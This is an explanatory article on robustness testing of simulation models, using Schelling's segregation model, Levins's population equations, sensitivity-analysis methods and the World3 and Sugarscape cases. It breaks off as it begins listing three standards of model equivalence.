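# Robustness testing of simulation models: parameter changes, alternative mechanisms, and what a robust result shows

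## What a simulation model is and what can be varied in it

A simulation model is a simplified representation of some part of the world, called its target system, that people can run and observe. The modeller chooses a starting state, the model changes step by step according to fixed rules, and the modeller records the result. Most simulation models are now computer programs, but they can also be physical. During the Second World War, American engineers began building a concrete scale model of the Mississippi basin, covering about 200 acres, that simulated a day of river flow in five minutes. Ecologists, climate scientists, social scientists and cosmologists rely on simulations largely because nobody can run experiments on a whole city or a whole galaxy.

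Every model leaves things out and makes things up, so a striking result may be an artefact of some arbitrary, simplifying or faulty feature of the model rather than a consequence of the assumptions the modeller had in mind. Modellers try to tell the difference by robustness testing, in which they change something in the model, run it again and see whether the result persists. A result is robust if it persists under a stated set of changes. The set matters because a result can persist under one sort of change and vanish under another.

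### Input, mechanism and output

*How simulations fail* (Grim, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2011) divides a simulation into input conditions, mechanism and output conditions. In a weather forecast, the input conditions are today's winds, temperatures and pressures. The mechanism is whatever turns input into output, here the equations that update the weather from one moment to the next. The output is the predicted weather for tomorrow. What counts as each part depends on the user's purpose. For example, someone who wants to follow a storm through the night will treat a whole series of states as the output, not just the state at noon.

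People use this structure in different ways depending on what they already know. A forecaster takes the input and the mechanism as known and looks to the output for news. Someone who wants an explanation already knows how things started and how they ended, and hopes to learn the mechanism. (Grim and colleagues also discuss retrodiction, where the unknown is the starting state, as in simulations of the collision that may have formed the Moon.)

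A successful run shows that a particular input and mechanism are enough to produce a particular output. That is all a forecaster needs, if both are right. Explaining the output takes more, because some other mechanism might also have been enough to produce it. Researchers therefore often present explanatory simulations only as how-possibly explanations, which are accounts of how something could arise, without the claim that it did arise that way.

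A simulation has many features that the modeller knows have no counterpart in the target system. In an example from Grim and colleagues, the ancient settlements in a simulated valley sit on small square plots and receive perfectly even rainfall. The modeller knows the real plots weren't square but assumes that their shape doesn't affect the result. One way to check this assumption is to vary the shape.

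### Schelling's model of segregation

Much of this literature uses the example of a model of how neighbourhoods divide by colour. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) wanted to know what happens when individuals sort themselves without anyone organising it. His was one of the first agent-based models, in which each individual, or agent, has its own rules of behaviour and the modeller watches what pattern forms in the group. He ran it by hand and told readers they could repeat it in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper.

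Schelling scattered 138 counters of two kinds, in about equal numbers, at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. He left the other 70 squares empty so that counters could move. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it. Each counter has a threshold, the smallest share of neighbours of its own kind at which it stays put. A counter below its threshold moves to the nearest empty square where it would meet the threshold, counting horizontal and vertical steps. Counters move one at a time until none is below its threshold.

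Suppose the threshold is one third, and an agent has eight neighbours, two of them from its own group. That is 25 percent, which is too few, so the agent moves. If it finds an empty square with five neighbours, two of them from its own group, it has 40 percent and stays. Its move also affects the neighbours it left behind. One from its own group may have had six neighbours, two of them from that group, which was exactly the third it needed to stay. That neighbour now has one out of five, or 20 percent, and will move when its turn comes.

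Schelling's most striking boards came from a threshold of one half, meaning that a counter was content if at least half its neighbours were like itself. At the start, 43 of the 138 counters were discontented, and the average counter had about half its neighbours like itself. Once the counters had settled, the share of like neighbours was about four fifths for one group and five sixths for the other, and the number of counters with no unlike neighbour had risen from 13 to 54. When he worked through the same starting board in a different order, the two groups separated even more.

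This result is surprising because none of the counters required it. A chequerboard or alternating diagonal stripes would have given each counter the half it required, but the moves produced nothing like either pattern. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer what individuals want from the pattern they make together.

Retellings often put the threshold lower, and can overstate the segregation Schelling found at that level. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, write that agents who want only a third of their neighbours to be like themselves still end up in homogeneous neighbourhoods. On Schelling's own boards, a demand of about one third produced segregation that he called "slight", with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, compared with four or more at a demand of one half. The 2023 description fits later computer versions better. In *Segregation*,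 a model included with the modelling program NetLogo, agents who demand 30 percent like neighbours end up with about 70 percent on average.

Part of the gap may come from rounding. Schelling had to express "about one third" in whole neighbours, so he required one like neighbour for agents with up to four neighbours and two for agents with five or more. A strict 30 percent rule requires one more like neighbour than Schelling's when an agent has four, seven or eight neighbours, so it makes the agent with two out of eight move, when Schelling's rule would have let it stay. The NetLogo agents also search for a new home differently, and the opposite edges of their board join up.

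### Changing a number, a rule or the whole framework

Schelling began with a simpler version in which the counters are arranged in a line, and he listed five things that could easily be varied: the size of the neighbourhood, the required share of like neighbours, the ratio of one group to the other, the starting arrangement and the rules of movement. The first three are parameters, numbers that a modeller can change without changing the rules. When he shrank the neighbourhood from four counters on each side to three, the line still broke up into alternating clusters, but their average length fell from about 12 counters to 7 or 8. A robustness test should therefore specify whether it is testing the presence of clusters or their size.

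Changing a rule alters the model's mechanism, not just a parameter value. In one variant of Schelling's board game, the rule used a number of like neighbours instead of a proportion. Each counter needed three of its own kind on the eight surrounding squares, and unlike neighbours counted the same as empty squares. The counters still separated, to just over 75 percent like neighbours, although the rule included no aversion to the other group. A later extension, *Introducing two extensions of Schelling's segregation model* (2020), from the CoMSES online model library, replaces the sharp threshold with preferences that rise smoothly to a peak at some ideal mix. Chance also plays a part in whether its agents move. Researchers have disputed whether segregation persists when preferences are graded in ways like this.

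A modeller can also keep the question but change the framework. One can write equations for the whole system and derive its behaviour from them, instead of moving counters around. Zhang (2004), taking up an idea of the economist Peyton Young, analysed Schelling's model as a stochastic dynamical system, one whose state changes over time partly by chance. This was worth trying because, as Hayes (2013) remarks, people had explored dozens of variants by simulation, but mathematicians could prove little about the model and could not establish whether it always settles down.

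*The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008), a study of predator-prey models, is the source of the usual names for what these tests establish. A result has parameter robustness if it persists when the parameters change within a stated range, structural robustness if it persists when the modeller changes or replaces rules or causal assumptions, and representational robustness if it persists in a different modelling framework. Their example of representational robustness is the Volterra principle, which ecologists first derived from equations for whole populations and which Weisberg and Reisman found again when they simulated individual animals.

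The borders between these kinds of change are not always sharp. Changing the size of the neighbourhood means changing a parameter if the program has a variable for it, but rewriting a rule if the program lists the eight adjacent squares one by one. Houkes and colleagues say only that a change of framework is intuitively "larger" than a change of structure. They add that successful tests of representational robustness are hard to find, whereas modellers vary parameters and assumptions all the time.

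The terminology is also inconsistent. Some authors call parameter testing "sensitivity analysis", but in many fields that term is broader and includes, for example, finding which inputs affect the output most. In the philosopher James Woodward's scheme, which Houkes and Vaesen summarise in *Robust!*, inferential robustness means that a conclusion drawn from data holds under different modelling assumptions, and derivational robustness means that a model still produces an observable result under different settings. Lisciandra suspects that the confusion arose partly because several authors published their classifications within a few years of each other.

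### Levins's proposal

The idea of looking for agreement among models is older than any of these labels. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) argued that biologists have to simplify their models. A faithful model of populations that evolve and interact might need a hundred simultaneous equations, and some of its parameters would each take a lifetime to measure. Even if someone solved the equations, the answer would mean nothing to a human reader. Levins thought that biologists could not maximise generality, realism and precision all at once, and he preferred to give up precision.

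Levins still had to address the doubt that a model's result might be an artefact of its simplifications. Anyone who uses a map knows that its colours and the fibres of its paper don't represent the land, but it is often unclear which features of a mathematical model are similarly irrelevant. His answer was to treat the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they lead to similar results, the modeller has what Levins called a robust theorem.

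Levins's example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they come to live under a wide range of conditions. One of his models had two habitats and compared how well each type of organism did in both. Another allowed a continuous range of environments and assumed that doing well in one did not help an organism in any other. Neither model included genetics, so he added a third with a single gene that had two variants. All three models supported the claim.

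He also gave an example of a theorem that fails, and the algebra is short enough to follow. The logistic equation, a standard description of population growth, is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r its intrinsic rate of growth and K the number that the environment can support. From this equation one can derive that a high r leads to a smaller average population. The reason is that a high r speeds up growth when x is below K, but also speeds up the crash when x is above it, and Levins doubted that anybody had meant r to do the latter. Now suppose that predators remove a constant fraction p of the population, so that the right-hand side loses a term px. Growth and loss then balance at

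x = K(1 − p/r)

which goes up as r goes up. With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, a growth rate of 0.2 gives a population of 500, and a growth rate of 0.5 gives 800. One extra term has reversed the conclusion. Levins called this theorem fragile and would not assert it as a biological fact.

Later work stated robust theorems more exactly. The assumptions shared by all the models that agree on a result are their common core, and the theorem has the form "other things being equal, if the common core holds, the result follows." On the separate question of whether agreement among models is any evidence about the world, Weisberg (2005) defends a version of Levins's idea against its critics in *Robustness Analysis*.

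### Robust systems, working code and fit to the world

Scientists also call a real system robust when it can tolerate disturbances. A biologist, for example, may call an organism robust because it keeps functioning when the temperature drops or food runs short. The robustness of a result instead concerns the changes that modellers make to their models.

A result can be robust even when the system it describes is fragile, as Schelling's paper illustrates. If people refuse to live as a very small minority, a fully segregated town is robust in the biologist's sense, because nobody will be the first to move into an area where the other group dominates. If people refuse to be in any minority, a mixed town is fragile, because the smaller group leaves unless the mix is exactly half and half. The fragility of the mixed town could still be a very robust result if it appeared in many different models.

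Two other checks on a model are verification and validation. *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) defines verification as checking the program against its design. Validation is checking the model against its target. Suppose a program always divides an agent's number of like neighbours by eight. This is a bug in Schelling's main model, where the design is to divide by the number of occupied neighbouring squares, because the program treats empty squares as unlike neighbours. In his variant where counters need only three like neighbours, the same code is correct, at least away from the edges of the board. The programmer can tell whether the code is correct by looking at the design, without knowing anything about real cities.

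Validation requires knowledge of real cities, because it means checking whether people choose homes in anything like the way the agents do, whether the starting conditions are plausible, and whether the output resembles actual maps. Schelling's model leaves plenty of room for doubt. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page in an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and did not claim that either was less powerful than the process he was studying.

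How much of this matters depends on whether the model is good enough for a particular use, which is called its adequacy for purpose. On a view reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who only wants to show that moderate preferences could divide a town does not need to validate the model empirically. Using the model to explain why a particular American city is segregated requires evidence from that city.

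## Testing a result against changes in the parameters

Levins's equation for a population that loses animals to predators has only three parameters (the growth rate r, the capacity K and the predators' share p), so a parameter test can be done with a pocket calculator. The population settles at K(1 − p/r) if r is greater than p, and otherwise declines toward zero. Suppose an ecologist sets K at 1,000, r at 0.5 and p at 0.25, sees the population level off at 500, and wants to know whether its survival is robust or depends on those particular values.

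### Setting up the test

The ecologist first has to decide what counts as survival. A population in this equation can shrink to a thousandth of an animal and beyond, but it never quite reaches zero, so on a literal reading it survives at every setting. The ecologist therefore needs a criterion such as "at least one animal is left", and should choose it before the runs, without knowing which criterion would give the preferred answer.

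A criterion can also change meaning as the parameters change. In Schelling's model, a modeller might say that segregation has appeared when the average agent has at least 70 percent like neighbours. With two groups of equal size, this is well above the roughly 50 percent that a random arrangement gives. But the ratio of the groups is one of the parameters on Schelling's list. When one group makes up 80 percent of the agents, a random arrangement gives 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). At nine to one it gives 82 percent, so the model would meet the criterion before any agent had moved. The modeller can avoid this problem by measuring how far the percentage of like neighbours exceeds that of a random arrangement.

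The range over which a parameter is varied is better based on the spread of repeated measurements, disagreement among published values, or a physical limit. Moving every parameter 10 percent either way ignores how well each value is known. The safety model for the nuclear waste repository planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada illustrates the risk of choosing too narrow a range. It consisted of 286 sub-models and relied on the assumption that water takes a very long time to seep down through the rock. Geologists then reported chlorine-36, apparently from atomic bomb tests, deep inside the mountain, which could mean raising the relevant parameter by a factor of ten thousand. Sampling the original range, however thoroughly, would not have shown how the model behaves at such high values.

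Run length matters most near the threshold between survival and extinction. If r is 0.30 a year and p is 0.31, the population will die out, but slowly. Starting from 1,000 animals, it still has about 47 after 50 years and 18 after 100, and it takes some 350 years to fall below one. An ecologist who stopped every run at 50 years would record that the population survived. Modellers can guard against this by continuing some runs several times longer than seems necessary and checking whether the result changes, as it did for a well-known model of social norms. Many also discard the start of each run, when the output still reflects an arbitrary starting state.

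A model that includes chance needs repeated runs at each parameter setting. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*, describe a way to find how many runs are needed, with simulated tumours as their main example. The modeller keeps the parameters fixed, makes 20 batches of n runs each and compares the batches. If the batches differ much, chance still has too much influence on the results and n must be increased.

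The comparison uses the A-measure, the probability that a random run from one batch gives a higher output than a random run from another, with ties counting half. If neither batch tends to give higher outputs, the A-measure is 0.5. In an example from Hamis and colleagues, one batch has outputs 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the other has 6, 0, 0, 2 and 1. Of the 25 pairs, the first batch has the higher number in 14 and ties in 4, so the A-measure is (14 + 2)/25, or 0.64. By convention, a value between 0.44 and 0.56 counts as a small difference, and n is large enough when comparisons between batches stay within that range. The convention has no deep justification. It is based on thresholds that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s for a different statistic, and Cohen warned researchers to choose thresholds that suited their own work.

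This procedure suits quantities such as the size of a tumour. For yes-or-no results, elementary probability is a better guide. If an effect appears in all of 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because at that rate 20 runs would all succeed about one time in 20. If it appears in all of 300 runs, by the same reasoning, the limit is 1 percent.

### One parameter at a time

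The most popular way to vary the parameters is to change one at a time and keep the others at their usual values (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*). Suppose the ecologist thinks that r lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and p between 0.1 and 0.4. With p at its usual 0.25, lowering r to 0.3 leaves 167 animals. With r at its usual 0.5, raising p to 0.4 leaves 200. But if r is 0.3 and p is 0.4 at the same time, the population dies out.

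An ecologist might have predicted this by adding the two losses, 333 and 300, which together exceed the original 500 animals. But this method works only when the separate effects are a fair guide to the joint effect, and changing one parameter at a time can't show whether they are.

Changing one parameter at a time takes little computation, and any change in the output must come from that parameter. If the program crashes, the modeller knows which setting caused it. Hamis and colleagues call this procedure "Robustness Analysis", so a robustness analysis reported in a biology paper may test much less than the name suggests.

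Saltelli and Annoni's objection is geometric. Rescale every parameter so that its range runs from 0 to 1. With two parameters the possible combinations form a square, with three a cube, and with k parameters a k-dimensional cube. Someone who starts at the centre and moves one parameter at a time stays on lines parallel to the edges, and never gets further from the centre than half the length of an edge. All the tested points therefore lie inside a ball that just touches the faces of the cube. For an even number of parameters, the share of the cube that the ball fills is

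π^(k/2) / (2^k × (k/2)!)

If a modeller varies one parameter at a time from the centre of the parameter space, every point tried lies within the largest ball that fits inside that space. With all the parameter ranges scaled to the same length, the ball fills π/4, or about 79 percent, of the space for two parameters, 31 percent for four, and 0.25 percent for ten. With ten parameters, nearly all of the space therefore lies outside the ball, towards the corners, and each corner is more than three times as far from the centre as any point tried. Saltelli (2016) describes leaving the other 99.75 percent unexplored as "a state of total blindness" about the model's behaviour.

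Even the ball overstates the volume tested, because the test points lie on lines, which have no volume. The shape formed by joining the outermost test points fills half of the square for two parameters and less than one part in three million of the cube for ten.

However, the argument concerns only where the points lie, not how any particular model behaves in the corners. If the parameters' effects are additive, the one-at-a-time results are enough to work out every corner. Some corners may also be very implausible, since they require every parameter to be extreme at once. And no practical design can fill a ten-dimensional cube, which has 1,024 corners alone. But points scattered over the whole cube can land anywhere in it, so the proportion of points where the result fails is a fair estimate of the proportion of the cube where it fails. Points confined to the central lines can't provide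 this estimate, however many there are.

### Moving several parameters together

In a full grid, the modeller picks a few values of every parameter and runs every combination. Five evenly spaced values of r and five of p make 25 runs. The result fails in the three runs (12 percent) where p equals or exceeds r, although the failing combinations take up only about 4 percent of the ecologist's box. A coarse grid exaggerates whatever happens at the edges of the box because many of its points lie there. The greater difficulty is computing time. Five values of each of ten parameters make 9,765,625 combinations, which would take 16 weeks at one second per run. A grid can also miss anything narrower than the gaps between its points.

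Latin hypercube sampling makes better use of a small number of runs. For 100 runs, the modeller divides each parameter's range into 100 equal slices and draws one value from each slice. Each run then combines one value of every parameter, matched at random, and no value is used twice. With two parameters, a grid of 100 runs would try only ten values of each, whereas this design tries 100.

This even coverage applies only to each parameter's range taken separately. The combinations of values are still random, and if the result fails in one thousandth of the parameter space, 100 random points will miss the failure about nine times in ten.

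When a model is slow and has dozens of parameters, most of which probably don't matter, modellers often begin with a screening method named after the statistician Max Morris. They start from a random combination of parameter values and change one parameter at a time by a fixed step, keeping each change, until every parameter has changed once. With ten parameters, this takes 11 runs and gives one measured effect for each parameter. They then repeat the process from perhaps ten other starting points. If a parameter's effects are always close to zero, the modeller can hold it constant. If its effects are large from some starting points and small from others, the parameter either has a nonlinear influence or interacts with other parameters, and the method cannot distinguish between the two.

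Morris screening repeats the one-at-a-time test from many starting points, which removes much of the geometric objection to that test. However, it ranks the parameters and does not show where the result holds.

To draw such a map, the modeller marks each sampled combination as a pass or a fail and looks for the boundary between them. With two parameters, a plot is enough. With more, some analysts use scenario discovery, in which algorithms search for boxes in parameter space where failures are common, such as "growth below 0.35 and predation above 0.3". Boxes are easy to describe, but boundaries often run at an angle to their sides. The ecologist's boundary is the diagonal r = p, so no rectangle fits the triangle of failures very well. Other algorithms can make slanting cuts, but the resulting rules are harder to explain.

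A result can also fail at both low and high values of a parameter. In computer versions of Schelling's model, agents who demand very few like neighbours have little reason to sort themselves. Agents who demand nearly all like neighbours rarely find an acceptable square, so they keep moving and the board stays mixed. A modeller who tested only demands for between 30 and 60 percent like neighbours would miss both failures.

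Many modellers have published without any such test. Only 12 percent of the simulation studies published in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* in 2009 and 2010, and 24 percent of those in *Ecological Modelling*, included any systematic sensitivity analysis. One reason was that few modellers in these fields were trained in the design of experiments. These figures are old, and sensitivity analysis has become easier since. Spartan, a free software package that Hamis and colleagues recommend, carries out the batch comparison, the one-at-a-time test and the Latin hypercube analysis.

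### Measuring each parameter's share of the variation

With a few thousand runs to spare, a modeller can calculate how much each parameter contributes to the variation in the output. The standard measures are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let Y be the output and X_i one of the parameters, and let all the parameters vary independently over their ranges. The first-order index of X_i is

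S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Each value of X_i has an average output, found by holding X_i at that value while everything else varies. The numerator is the variance of these averages. Dividing it by the total variance of Y gives the index, which is the share of that variance that X_i accounts for by itself. If the index is 0.6, learning the true value of X_i would remove 60 percent of the variance on average.

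The total-effect index is

ST_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

where X_~i stands for all the parameters except X_i. This time the modeller fixes everything else, measures how much Y still varies as X_i moves, and averages that over the settings of the other parameters. The total effect therefore includes whatever X_i does in combination with others.

A parameter's first-order index can be 0 while its total-effect index is 1. This happens in a model whose output is the product of two parameters, Y = X_1 × X_2, each varying evenly and independently between −1 and 1. If X_1 is held at 0.8, the output runs from −0.8 to 0.8 as X_2 varies, and averages zero. The average is also zero for every other value of X_1, so the averages have no variance and S_1 is 0. But fixing X_2 leaves the output's variance unchanged on average, and all of that variance then comes from X_1, so the total-effect index of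 X_1 is 1. By symmetry, X_2 has the same two indices, and all of the output's variance comes from the interaction between the parameters.

A one-at-a-time test from the centre would miss this interaction. With X_2 held at zero, the output is zero for every value of X_1, and vice versa, so the model appears to do nothing. Morris screening would detect the interaction. Raising X_1 by one unit changes the output by the current value of X_2, which is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. These effects cancel when averaged with their signs, but their average size is about one half, so users of the method look at the sizes.

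Sobol indices depend on the parameter ranges, and changing the ranges can change the indices greatly. If X_1 and X_2 each run from 0 to 2 instead, the same product gives first-order indices of 3/7, or 0.43, and total effects of 4/7, or 0.57. The model's rules are the same, but the separate effects of the two parameters, which were zero before, now add up to 86 percent of the variance. Their interaction accounts for the other 14 percent.

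The calculation also takes many model runs. A common scheme needs N(k + 2), where k is the number of parameters and N is often a thousand or more, so a model with ten parameters often takes 12,000 runs or more. If the model includes randomness, each run may need to be repeated.

### Why a sensitive output can give a robust result

Suppose the ecologist finds that r accounts for most of the variation in the final population. This doesn't settle whether the population survives. A sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes and identifies which inputs are responsible, while a robustness test checks whether a particular claim about the output stays true. The same set of runs can serve for both, and they can show that the output is sensitive to a parameter even though the claim is robust to it.

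In Schelling's line of counters, a smaller neighbourhood shortened the clusters but did not remove them. The clustering was robust to this change even though the length of the clusters was sensitive to it.

A small parameter change can also make a claim false while barely changing the measured average. *Models we Can Trust* (Istrate, 2021) describes agents who can be in state A or state B and who all prefer A. Each agent moves to A when its turn comes, so eventually every agent is in A. Suppose instead that agents choose B by mistake in one of every thousand choices, on average. With 1,000 agents, the average share in A is then 99.9 percent, and a sensitivity analysis of that share would show almost no effect. But the claim that every agent ends up in A is now false, because all 1,000 are in A only about 37 percent of the time, and they don't stay there.

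Istrate replaces the claim with a more careful one, that in the long run each agent is in A with probability 1 − ε. This version holds for any error rate and becomes the original claim as ε approaches zero. This approach doesn't work for every result, because some results change abruptly at a critical value of a parameter. Istrate suggests checking whether the real system's parameters lie in a region where the result changes smoothly.

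To use Sobol indices in a robustness test, a modeller can score each run 1 if the result appears and 0 if it doesn't, then calculate the indices for those scores. The indices show which parameters determine whether the result appears. They are undefined for a perfectly robust result, because every run scores 1, so the variance of the scores, Var(Y), is zero and the formulas divide by it.

### Searching for a failure: the case of World3

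Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a rare failure, so a tester who suspects one can search for it directly. In *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models* (1998), the economist John H. Miller used an automatic search to try to "break" a model's implications, and demonstrated the method on the World3 model.

World3 is the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book in which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that economic and population growth could not continue on a finite planet. It simulates population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources from 1900 to 2100. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, all the model's resources are nonrenewable, so their stock can only fall, at a rate that depends on population and on use per person. In the standard run, population and industry grow past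 what the planet can support and then decline steeply, a pattern called overshoot and collapse.

Turner (2008) points out that the modellers wanted to understand the system's "broad behavior modes" and that they carried out a detailed sensitivity analysis of their own. They did not present the dates and heights of the curves as forecasts, so the result to test is the shape of the curves, which has passed some well-known tests. When the modellers doubled the initial stock of resources, industry grew for longer, but the collapse still came, this time mainly through pollution. Half a century later, *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) refitted the parameters and still found overshoot and collapse, though most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. Some parameters changed considerably, including the lifetime of industrial capital and the delay before pollution takes effect.

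However, these tests try only a very small part of the parameter space. Each new set of parameters is one point in a space with many dimensions, and nobody picked the points by looking for places where the model was likely to fail.

A search needs a measure of how close the model is to failing, limits on how far each parameter may move, and a rule for choosing what to try next. The ecologist could use the final population as the measure and keep to the ranges already chosen. A simple rule is to change one parameter by 0.05 and keep the change if the final population falls. After five kept changes from r = 0.5 and p = 0.25, r is no longer greater than p, and the population is certain to die out. Unlike a one-at-a-time test, the search doesn't return to the starting values after each step, so it can reach the corner.

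In a more complicated model, a rule this simple can get stuck at a point where every small change to the parameters strengthens the result but a larger change would break it. An alternative is a genetic algorithm, which starts with a batch of random parameter sets, keeps those that come closest to breaking the result, combines and slightly alters them to make a new batch, and repeats this many times.

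Miller's tests of World3 revealed small but powerful nonlinear effects that could point to weaknesses in the original model. Changing one parameter at a time tends to miss such effects, because changing several together can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

How serious a break is depends on how far the tester was allowed to change the parameters. A tester who can change every parameter tenfold can break almost any model, but a break within the uncertainty of the measurements is a real problem. The seriousness also depends on which result the tester was trying to change. If a combination of small adjustments greatly altered World3's population for 2100, the model would be unreliable for forecasting that population. To judge whether the adjustments also mattered for the model's original purpose, somebody would still have to check whether the curves overshoot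 and collapse.

When a result fails a test, the failure can lead to a better statement of the result. Istrate recommends studying what the failures have in common and rewriting the claim to exclude them. In the model with states A and B and no mistakes, an adversary who controls the order of turns can keep an agent in B for ever by never giving it a turn. The revised claim is that every agent ends up in A if each one eventually gets a turn. The original result already depended on this condition, but a modeller who always picked agents at random would have had no reason to notice it.

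An unsuccessful search for failures is harder to interpret. If the output gets gradually worse as the parameters approach a failure, the algorithm can follow that trend, so an unsuccessful search is stronger evidence of robustness than the same number of random runs. But if the failure is isolated, with no such trend around it, the search depends on luck as much as random sampling does.

### What it means to pass in 96 percent of cases

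The ecologist's population survives in about 96 percent of the box, where r runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and p from 0.1 to 0.4. This figure depends largely on the ranges chosen for r and p, so it should not be read as a real population's chance of surviving. With the same model and criterion, the share drops to 50 percent if both parameters run from 0 to 1, and to 12.5 percent if r runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and p from 0.3 to 0.5.

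Even when the ranges are agreed, the result also depends on how the ecologist samples them. If the ecologist samples p evenly between 0 and 1 and r evenly between 0.01 and 1, the population survives in about half the combinations. If the ecologist instead samples r evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that values between 0.01 and 0.1 come up as often as values between 0.1 and 1, the population survives in just over a fifth. Both are ordinary choices, and modellers often prefer the logarithmic scale when they are unsure even of a parameter's order of magnitude.

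The share is a probability only if the sampling reflects the evidence about the real values. More likely values should come up more often, and parameters that are correlated in nature should be correlated in the sample. If fast-breeding species tend to suffer heavier predation, the dangerous combination of slow breeding and heavy predation is rarer than independent sampling would make it. Another way to use evidence is to run the model with many combinations of parameter values, discard those that fail to reproduce known facts about the target system, such as the average size of the population and how much it varies from year to year, and check whether the result holds in the rest.

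Even a well-founded survival probability of this kind depends on the assumption that real populations grow and lose animals as Levins's equation describes. Sampling r and p cannot test that assumption.

Finding that a result holds in only a small share of parameter combinations doesn't refute it, for much the same reason. Critics showed that a well-known effect in a model of scientific networks appeared only in a small part of the parameter space, but they didn't show whether real research communities are in that part. With the ecologist's widest ranges, the population died out in half of all combinations. But if careful counts of one real population put r at 0.6 and p at 0.1, give or take a few hundredths, the model still clearly predicts that this population survives.

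## Testing a result by replacing the mechanism

In Levins's equation, predators eat a constant share of the population. At the ecologist's original settings, the population settles at 500 and the predators eat 125 animals a year. Replacing the last term of the equation, −px, with −125 makes them eat 125 animals a year regardless of the population's size. At 500 animals, growth still balances the losses. But if a hard winter cuts the population to 450, it shrinks faster and faster and dies out in 36 years, whereas under the old rule it would have recovered towards 500.

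Under the new rule, whether the population survives depends on its starting size. No values of r, K and p in the original equation can reproduce this, because for any given values the population either always recovers or always dies out, whatever its starting size. The ecologist discovers this dependence on starting size only by thinking of a different way for predators to feed.

A modeller can turn a change of mechanism into a numerical change by mixing the old and new mechanisms in adjustable proportions. *Spatio-temporal pattern formation under varying functional response parametrizations* (2025) compares two feeding rules, then mixes them this way to look for new behaviour in between. The proportion is an ordinary parameter, so any of the usual sampling methods would work on it, but the modeller still has to supply the second rule.

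### Choosing the replacement

The modeller first names the rule that supposedly produces the result and states what it does. In Schelling's model this might be the threshold, which makes agents leave when they have too few like neighbours. The modeller then lists other rules that would have the same effect, such as a preference that changes smoothly with the mix of neighbours. A run in which agents move regardless of who lives next to them is also useful, because if segregation still appeared, the threshold could not be responsible for it.

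Alternative mechanisms should be plausible before anyone runs them. Houkes and Vaesen point out that someone could model predators and prey as weights joined by springs, but if that model didn't produce the expected result, nobody would conclude that the result wasn't robust.

A new rule usually brings new parameters, and choosing them carelessly can create a difference in results that has little to do with the rule. The 2025 comparison of feeding rules dealt with this by fitting the second curve to the first using least squares, which made the two as close as their shapes allowed. The example above uses 125 animals a year for the same reason, so that both rules remove the same number at 500.

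The modeller then swaps one rule at a time, for the same reason as with parameters. The number of simulations grows quickly when there are several rules to vary. *Modeling herbivore functional responses causing boom‐bust dynamics following predator removal* (2021) tried different types of feeding curve for herbivores eating plants and for predators eating herbivores. It ran about 2,400 simulations for each of 1,000 random communities, or about 2.4 million in total.

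Replacing one mechanism at a time shares a weakness with varying one parameter at a time. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, warns that a result may survive when the modeller drops either of two simplifications alone but fail when the modeller drops both, because each earlier version of the model may have relied on the simplification it kept.

Sometimes a modeller can't replace one rule without disturbing the rest of the model. The economist Paul Krugman's model of why industry concentrates in certain regions assumes that part of every shipment melts in transit, like an iceberg. This is a strange account of transport costs, and critics asked whether the results depended on it. The assumption keeps transport costs at a constant fraction of the price, which helps make the equations solvable. Lisciandra (2017), in *Robustness analysis and tractability in modeling*, reports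 that economists found it hard to fit other cost functions into the model. A function under which prices rose ever more slowly with distance would also have upset the balance between concentration and dispersal that the model was built to study.

Lisciandra distinguishes this kind of test from replacing an unrealistic assumption with a more realistic one. If the more realistic rule gives a different answer, the modeller has a reason to prefer that answer. When neither rule is more realistic, a different answer only shows that the result depends on which rule is used.

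### Deciding whether two models agree

Two mechanisms rarely produce exactly the same output, so the modeller has to decide in advance how close is close enough. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues worked out standards for this in *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996) while trying to make two very different programs produce the same results.

The first program was Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Its agents, which one can think of as villages, stand on a square grid. Each agent has five attributes, such as dress or religious practice, and each attribute has fifteen possible values. The program picks a random agent, one of its neighbours and one attribute. If the two have the same value for that attribute, the agent copies the neighbour on some other attribute where they differ. Similar neighbours therefore tend to become more similar, while neighbours with nothing in common never influence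 each other. The run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, and the program counts the cultural regions that remain.

The second program, Sugarscape, was Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's artificial society, whose agents move, eat sugar, trade, fight and reproduce. It had about 20,000 lines of code, while Axelrod's program had 1,500. Epstein and Axtell stopped their agents from moving, put one on every cell and gave them Axelrod's copying rule. Then the team compared the number of regions in the two programs under twelve settings.

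In eleven of the twelve, statistical tests found no significant difference. The exception was the 20-by-20 grid, where Axelrod's model ended with 16.25 regions on average and the modified Sugarscape with 9.23. The team traced the gap to the order in which agents took their turns. Axelrod's program drew a new agent at random every time, so some agents acted several times before others had acted once, but in Sugarscape every agent acted once per round. The team had noticed this difference beforehand and thought it too small to matter. Once they gave Sugarscape Axelrod's order, its average rose to 14.8 and the tests no longer separated the two programs. (A detail of about this size later undid a published result on cooperation between agents with matching tags.)

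From this work came three standards of equivalence:

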